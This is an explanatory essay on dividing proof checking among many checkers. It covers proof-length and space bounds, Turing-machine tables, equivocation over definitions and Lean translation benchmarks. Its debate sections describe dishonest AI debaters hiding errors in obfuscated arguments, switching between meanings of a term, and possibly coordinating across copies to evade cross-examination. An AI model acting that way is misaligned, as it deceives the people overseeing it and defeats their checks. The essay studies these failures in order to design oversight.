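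If the author may drop assumptions in any order, a proof of n lines grows to at most a constant times n² lines. Mathematicians usually nest their assumptions, so that the last one introduced is the first one dropped. For such proofs, Bonet and Buss show that about n·α(n) lines are enough, where α(n) grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for a proof anyone could write down. These bounds apply to the number of lines, not symbols, and a line that lists twenty assumptions is longer. Still, they suggest that stating the scope of every step needn't make a proof much longer, as long as checkers can share results.

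### How much must the record hold at once?

A shared record can be enormous even if each checker reads only three lines of it. Ben-Sasson and Nordström (2010), in *Understanding Space in Proof Complexity*, examine what happens when the record must also be small. They model a refutation as a presentation on a blackboard, where the presenter may write down a starting clause, infer a new line from those on the board, or erase a line. The refutation's space is the largest number of lines on the board at one time, and its length is the total number of lines written, including those rewritten after being erased.

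Some formulas can be refuted on a small board if the presenter has plenty of time, and have a short refutation if the board is large, but no short refutation fits on a small board. The table gives four families of such formulas, where n is the size of the formula and constant factors are left out.

| Board that is just large enough for some refutation | Board that allows a refutation of length n | Length required on boards in between |
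|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of lines | √n | (n/s)² with s lines |
| Any number that grows with n, however slowly | About n^(1/3) | More than any polynomial |
| (log n)² | n/log n | At least n^(c log log n), for some constant c |
| A small multiple of n/log n | n | Exponential in some power of n |

In the first family, if n is a million, a presenter with a board of 1,000 lines can give a refutation of about a million lines. With a board of ten lines, the presenter has to write about ten billion lines. In the second and fourth families, the long lengths apply only when the board is at least somewhat smaller than the size in the middle column.

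The lower bounds hold even if the presenter can infer, in a single step, any clause that follows from what is on the board. With room for all n starting clauses, such a presenter could copy them out and declare a contradiction in n + 1 lines. But in the last family, if the board is even slightly too small for this, the presenter must write exponentially many lines.

The formulas come from networks like the triangle above, with changes that make each result harder to store. Ben-Sasson and Nordström built them to be difficult, and the theorems don't show that ordinary mathematical arguments have the same trade-off. The theorems also don't apply to checkers with a permanent archive, who never have to erase anything. They are more relevant when each worker leaves a short note for the next. If a worker deletes a result that later steps use and nobody kept a copy, someone has to derive it again,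 which may require other results that earlier workers deleted.

Tree-like refutations need little memory. A program that refutes a formula by trying both values of one variable, then both values of the next, only has to remember the choices on its current path, which is at most one value per variable. But its running time grows very quickly, because its work corresponds to a tree-like refutation. *The blue pebbling cost and the space in tree-like and negative Resolution* (2026) likewise describes the gaps in space between general resolution and its restricted forms as much smaller than the gaps in length. A tree of people who each handle one question and then forget it would also need little memory but could take a very long time.

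### Turning a computation into local checks

Many arguments rest on a computation, such as a search through thousands of cases. Checkers can divide the computation into parts as well, by writing out the computer's memory at each step. This method comes from the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, a result from the early 1970s that translates questions about computations into questions about logical formulas.

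A Turing machine has a row of cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. One such machine adds one to a binary number, starting at the rightmost digit. If the head reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0, it writes 1 and stops. Given 011 (three), the machine produces 100 (four).

| Time | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, head |
| 1 | 0 | 1, head | 0 |
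| 2 | 0, head | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1, head, stopped | 0 | 0 |

Each entry depends only on the entry above it and that entry's immediate neighbours. For example, to check the middle cell at time 1, a checker looks at the three cells at time 0. The head is on the right and reads 1, so it must move to the middle, and the middle cell must keep its 1. The answer in the last row is correct if the first row contains the right input and every entry passes.

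For a computation of T steps, the table can have about T² entries, because the head can reach at most T + 1 cells. A million steps could need a trillion entries. Nearly all of them repeat the entry above, because the machine changes at most one cell per step.

A shorter record lists only what the machine reads and writes. Each entry gives a time, the address of a memory cell, the action and the value. Checkers can go through the entries in time order and confirm that the program takes the right action at each step, given its previous state and the value it has just read. But they also need to know that each value read is the one most recently written to that address. That write may have happened a million steps earlier, so checkers face the same problem as they do with a distant definition.

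Sorting the record by address, and by time within each address, brings the two entries together.

| Address | Time | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Write | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | Read | 8 |
| 7 | 1 | Write | 5 |
| 7 | 3 | Write | 6 |
| 7 | 5 | Read | 5 |

The last line is wrong because address 7 held 6 at the time, and a checker can see this from the line directly above.

A checker also has to confirm that the sorted record contains the same entries as the original. A sorting network makes this possible with a fixed pattern of comparisons. Each comparison puts two entries in the right order, so a checker can judge it from those two entries alone. Batcher's odd–even merge sort, a standard network, uses about 100 million comparisons for a million entries, which is about ten thousand times fewer than a trillion.

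All these checks rely on the table or record not changing once checking starts. Several checkers look at the same entry, and a dishonest author who could answer them separately might give each one consistent answers that contradict what the others were told.

### Letting an opponent choose the check

Even 100 million small checks are too many for people. In a debate, an opponent chooses which check a person should make. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers two competing models that try to convince a verifier, who can ask for human judgements. The paper calls a debate "doubly efficient" if the honest model needs little more effort than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is.

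In a simple version, one model writes out a computation whose rules everyone agreed on in advance, including the points where it relies on a person's judgement. A second model, the opponent, picks one entry to challenge. The verifier checks that entry against the few others it depends on, and consults a person only if the entry records a human judgement. If the final answer is wrong, at least one entry must break the rules, and an honest opponent can find it by running the same computation. If every entry is correct, a dishonest opponent's challenge will fail. One local check is therefore enough, even for an error that a random sample would almost certainly miss.

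Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of models that write legal contracts. A human rater would see a small, fixed number of sentences, however long the contract is. People are not perfectly consistent, so the researchers extend their results to judgements that vary at random. They formalised the main theorem of that extension in Lean.

The earliest proposal for debate, by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, assumed that the models had unlimited computing power. Limits on that power matter because an opponent has to find the flaw in an argument. In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater makes an argument whose error is extremely hard to locate. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to identify the faulty step. Agreeing on the computation beforehand helps because the opponent can repeat it, but most people who write an argument choose their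 own steps.

*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with no opponent, in which a single model convinces the verifier about computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as a human judge. An opponent is useful only if it is able and willing to expose mistakes, so doing without one would remove a substantial assumption.

### Where informal arguments differ

A line in a formal proof keeps its meaning when copied to another page, and a valid rule never turns true premises into a false conclusion. A proof with a million steps can therefore be as certain as one with ten. Barkallah and colleagues' theorem about short contexts for prose proofs needs similar conditions, since it assumes that the argument is already written as short modules with explicit premises.

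Checking steps one at a time can fail when an argument depends on a vague word. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap, and taking one grain away from a heap seems to leave a heap. A checker who sees just one of these steps has no good reason to reject it, but 9,999 of them lead to the conclusion that a single grain is a heap. The usual method of making steps smaller doesn't help, since each step looks acceptable because it is small.

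Evidence is also hard to divide because its combined weight depends on whether the pieces are independent. Suppose that forty witnesses support a claim whose odds start at 1 to 100, and that each one's testimony alone would multiply those odds by 1.2. If the witnesses are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, to nearly 15 to 1 in favor of the claim. A chain of checkers could easily calculate this, each multiplying the running total by 1.2. But if all forty witnesses are repeating the same rumour, the odds should rise only once, to 1.2 to 100.

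Every multiplication is correct in both cases. The mistake is treating the witnesses as independent, and nobody can judge whether they are from one witness and a running total. Checkers could compare all 780 pairs of witnesses, but two people may have nothing obvious in common until the checker reads what a third person said about them. Ought's judges had a similar difficulty with film reviews, where the details needed for a correction were sometimes too scattered to fit in a short quotation.

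An opponent can bring some of these distant facts together for a rater. For example, a contract clause saying "the supplier may end this agreement after the notice period" looks harmless until the opponent quotes it alongside a sentence from another page that sets the notice period at one hour. But if a contract is unfair because fifty minor duties together leave one side with no time to do anything else, quoting two sentences won't show the problem. If the contract states how many hours each duty takes, the opponent could add them up and the rater could check the total. Otherwise, the rater has to judge roughly how much work all fifty duties involve, which means reading most of the contract.

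## How can checkers be sure that a term means the same thing in every branch?

The contract clause about the notice period looked harmless because the text that defined its meaning was on another page. A word can cause similar trouble if it means one thing in one part of an argument and something else in another. Logicians call this equivocation. It is hard to detect in a tree of checked steps because the two uses usually go to different checkers.

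### Two meanings of "ring"

Suppose a proof never defines "ring" and contains these three steps.

1. Adding, subtracting or multiplying even integers always gives an even integer, so the even integers are a ring.
2. R is a ring, so R has an identity.
3. The even integers are a ring and every ring has an identity, so the even integers have an identity.

The conclusion is false, because the only integer that could serve as an identity is 1, which is odd. Yet all three checkers may pass their steps. The first uses a definition in which a ring need not have an identity, and the second uses one in which it must. The third doesn't need a definition, because the conclusion follows as long as "ring" means the same thing in both premises.

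Each step is valid under some definition of "ring", but no single definition makes all three valid. Step 1 fails if rings need an identity, and step 2 fails if they don't. In the earlier ring examples, a checker departed from the author's definition. Here the author gave none, so neither checker has clearly made a mistake. The third checker sees both conclusions but not the reasons for them. In a longer proof, the final claim would not be so obviously false.

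Someone who reads a whole proof can test one interpretation of a term against every use. *First Proof Second Batch* describes a solution that used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, and the solution was correct under that interpretation. Checkers who each saw only one step would have had to guess the meaning separately. Another solution had the opposite problem of using two names, "maj" and "m", for the same quantity, which is more likely to make checkers reject correct steps.

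### Why a wrong definition does more damage than a wrong step

In a tree of steps, no checker is assigned to a definition, because a definition is not an inference. Checkers who receive the definition take it as given. If the definition is wrong, they can all do their work well and still approve a proof about the wrong object.

An invalid step undermines only the statements that depend on it, and a second derivation of the same result can replace it. But a wrong definition can affect every step that uses the term, including those in the second derivation. If 40 steps use the term, correcting the definition means rechecking all 40. The Danus project lost 23 facts when it corrected its definition of "nilpotent".

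Referees found a faulty definition in a solution to Problem 10 of the second *First Proof* batch. The problem asks for a proof that some von Neumann algebras, which are collections of operators that generalise matrices to infinite dimensions, are "properly proximal". The solution defined a "boundary piece", roughly a set of operators that the theory treats as small. *FirstProofGradingBench*, the set of refereed proofs that Barkallah and colleagues assembled, lists this definition as incorrect and imprecise. It also lists a more ordinary error, in which a proof asserts without argument that an operation reverses a certain relation. A checker who saw only that step could have asked for the argument. The definition of a boundary piece has no visible gap, so a checker has to know the theory or look it up to find the error.

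The damage from such an error depends on the definition. In one solution to Problem 10, the definition of a related object omitted operator bimodules. Referees thought the approach was correct, and one estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to fix all the solution's problems. Another solution used an invented definition of proper proximality and cited a paper that predates the concept in the generality required. As a result, its whole strategy was irrelevant to the problem.

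Before checking any modules of a research proof, Barkallah and colleagues have a model compare the theorem with the assigned problem. This can catch a proof of an easier theorem, but it could miss the invented definition, because both statements would contain the words "properly proximal". Their checkers must also search the web for cited definitions and confirm that the objects in the proof are well defined. These checks are more likely to expose the invention.

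### One text for each term

The simplest safeguard is to keep one written definition of each term and check every use against it. For a term used 40 times, this takes 40 checks, while comparing every pair of uses takes 40 × 39 / 2 = 780. The 40 checks are enough because uses that all agree with the definition also agree with one another.

In each check, the checker tests whether the step is valid when the term has exactly the meaning given in the text. Step 2 fails if the text allows rings without an identity, and step 1 fails if it requires one. Either way, the equivocation becomes an ordinary invalid step that one checker can find.

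*TCSAlgBench* used a glossary of definitions copied word for word from each source paper. A program attached each definition to the problem statements that used the term or one of its aliases. Where a term still lacked a definition, a model chose a glossary entry and the program inserted its text, so the model couldn't reword it. The researchers read 40 statements that they had not used to develop the method and judged all of them faithful and self-contained. With a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7 per cent. Matching by word also misses cases where an author uses one word in two senses.

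Comparing readings between branches is more useful when no agreed text exists. Each checker can write down how they understood the term, and the organiser can compare the notes. With 40 checkers, comparing every pair of notes would take 780 comparisons, but sorting the notes into 20 pairs and comparing the two in each is enough to detect a single checker with a different reading. If four checkers shared the odd reading, random pairing would miss it only if the four were paired with one another, which happens about once in 480 times. But a difference between notes doesn't show which reading is right, and if all 40 checkers share the same wrong reading, their notes won't differ.

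### Examples that separate the readings

A checker who assumes the textbook meaning may write only "the usual definition", which doesn't help if textbooks differ. Asking about a borderline example is more informative. If the organiser asks everyone whether the even integers are a ring, the first checker in the example above will say yes and the second will say no, even if neither has noticed that "ring" is ambiguous.

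The same examples can test the definition itself. Someone who knows the subject lists a few objects the definition should include and a few it should exclude, then checks each once. The liquid tensor team did something similar for its formal definitions.

Each example distinguishes only the readings it was chosen to distinguish. Asking whether the even integers form a ring shows whether a ring needs an identity, but not whether its multiplication must be commutative. Asking about two-by-two matrices would show that. Someone has to think of these questions, though ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions could distinguish up to 1,024 combinations of readings.

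### Questioning the author about another branch

An opponent can look for equivocation by asking the author about one branch and quoting the answer in another. In the second half of 2019, a group at OpenAI that included Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano developed a version of this for debates between people. One debater defended the right answer to a tricky physics question and the other a wrong one. The group wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

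Ambiguity was a serious obstacle. The dishonest debater would argue that X is true and that X implies Y, using one meaning of X to make the first claim true and another to make the second true. For example, one question was about ice with a large air bubble inside, floating in water. "The displacement due to the iceberg" could refer to the ice alone or to the ice and the air, and the dishonest debater used whichever meaning suited the part being challenged. The honest debater could explain the switch, but judges found the explanation hard to follow, and it took up some of the limited text available.

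For a simpler example, suppose someone claims that there are five primes up to 10, three of them "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". When challenged on the first part, they list 2, 3 and 5, and when challenged on the second, they list 5 and 7. Each part is true if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the ranges overlap and the total counts 5 twice. If the second range leaves out 5, it contains only one prime.

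The group's remedy was cross-examination. The opponent questions a copy of the author from an earlier point in the debate, which has no access to later parts of the debate. In this example, the opponent would ask whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the opponent attacks the claim that this range contains two primes. If it says yes, the opponent attacks the step that adds three and two. If the author later contradicts the copy, the opponent can show the judge both answers. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers the opponent quotes.

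The same method would work on the proof about rings. The opponent asks a copy of the author whether a ring must have an identity, then challenges step 1 or step 2 depending on the answer. People can't be copied, so the OpenAI group had human debaters replay part of the debate when an answer seemed to have changed. This relied on the debaters' good faith.

Cross-examination also makes debate stronger in theory. Suppose an author claims that a computation passes from state X through state Y to state Z, and Y is too large to describe in full. A vague description of Y might fit X on one reading and Z on another, so the opponent can't tell which half to attack. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask earlier copies of the author about single digits of Y. If the copies usually give one answer and the author later relies on the other, ten independent questions will expose the contradiction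 more than 999 times in a thousand. This extends debate from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. The argument assumes that the opponent can predict the author's answers, as it might if both are copies of the same model.

The practical evidence is much weaker. The group found the method promising in several examples but reported no success rates. It also worried that a dishonest debater could evade every question, and that training might reward models for being unpredictable to one copy of themselves while coordinating with other copies.

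*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, still presents cross-examination as an answer to ambiguity, describing it as erasing an opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a proposition is true. Cross-examination doesn't solve the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem with a different protocol that works under certain stability assumptions.

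Later experiments have mostly tested other forms of debate or questioning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 with model judges. If its main finding also holds for disputes about meaning, an opponent who exposes an equivocation may convince a human checker but not a weak model. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) uses follow-up questions to reveal inconsistencies in models' explanations. This is a closer match, though it doesn't involve a debate.

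Results from a related task are discouraging. In *POIROT* (2026), a team of model agents tries to find out which member caused a failure. The agents assess themselves, share their assessments and then question one another. Averaged over nine combinations of model and benchmark, self-assessment raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, sharing lowered it by 12.9 and questioning raised it by only 0.4. The agents had already seen one another's accounts when they asked questions. Questioning an earlier copy avoids this. An organiser who wants to compare readings should probably collect them all before showing any checker what the others wrote.

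### What a proof assistant leaves to people

Lean prevents equivocation inside a proof. It ties every name to a definition, and if two parts of a proof use different definitions of "ring", it won't accept a result about one as a result about the other. But Lean can't check whether a definition matches what its author meant, so a person still has to judge that.

Mathlib, Lean's main library, gives every square matrix an "inverse" and sets it to zero when no true inverse exists. A textbook states that a nonempty set of matrices containing all products and inverses of its members also contains the identity matrix. A model's translation into Lean looked almost the same, but it was false. The set containing only the zero matrix meets the Lean conditions, because the "inverse" of zero is zero, but it doesn't contain the identity. Three human reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10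 for faithfulness.

The example comes from *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), in which models translated 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. If Lean accepted a translation, model judges compared it with the original. When the judges rejected a translation by GPT-5.2 with tools, people reviewed it. Two newer models reviewed the rejected translations from the other translators in the table.

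| Translator | Translations Lean accepted (of 227) | Rejected by model judges | Rejections found to be real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, single attempt | 54 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-5.2 with tools | 198 | 67 | 54 |
| GPT-6 Astra, single attempt | 214 | 25 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, single attempt | 218 | 29 | 3 |

At least 27 per cent of the translations that Lean accepted from GPT-5.2 with tools did not match the textbook's meaning. Feedback from Lean was part of the cause. Feedback alone raised the number of accepted translations from 54 to 203, but it also raised the number that the judges rejected from 9 to 76. A model that keeps revising a statement until Lean accepts it can change the statement's meaning. The same could happen in a tree if authors revise rejected steps until a checker passes them.

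The two newest models did far better, with known errors in 0.5 and 1.4 per cent of the translations that Lean accepted. Their true error rates may be higher because nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, the review misses about one error in six, and Opus 5.5 took part in reviewing its own work. Both models may also have seen the textbooks in training. Even a low rate matters when a theorem rests on many definitions. If each of 50 had an independent 1.4 per cent chance of being wrong, all 50 would be right only about half the time.

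One of Opus 5.5's errors closely resembles equivocation. Its translation was supposed to count the different groups with n elements, but Lean compared them all using the same built-in multiplication, so the count was 1 for every n, even though there are two groups with four elements.

When a statement has two translations, Lean can help compare their readings by checking a proof that each implies the other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and found proofs for 113. The other 70 pairs may also be equivalent, since the proof search was limited. Two translations that share a mistake will also pass this test.

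*TCSAlgBench* used a different check for the Lean versions of its problems. One model translated the Lean text back into English without seeing the original, and other models compared the two English versions. In the matrix example, the English translation might well use the word "inverses" again and hide the error. The paper therefore added a second check for artificial values such as Mathlib's inverse of zero. Of 398 statements, 221 passed both checks, but experts have not confirmed that those Lean versions are faithful.
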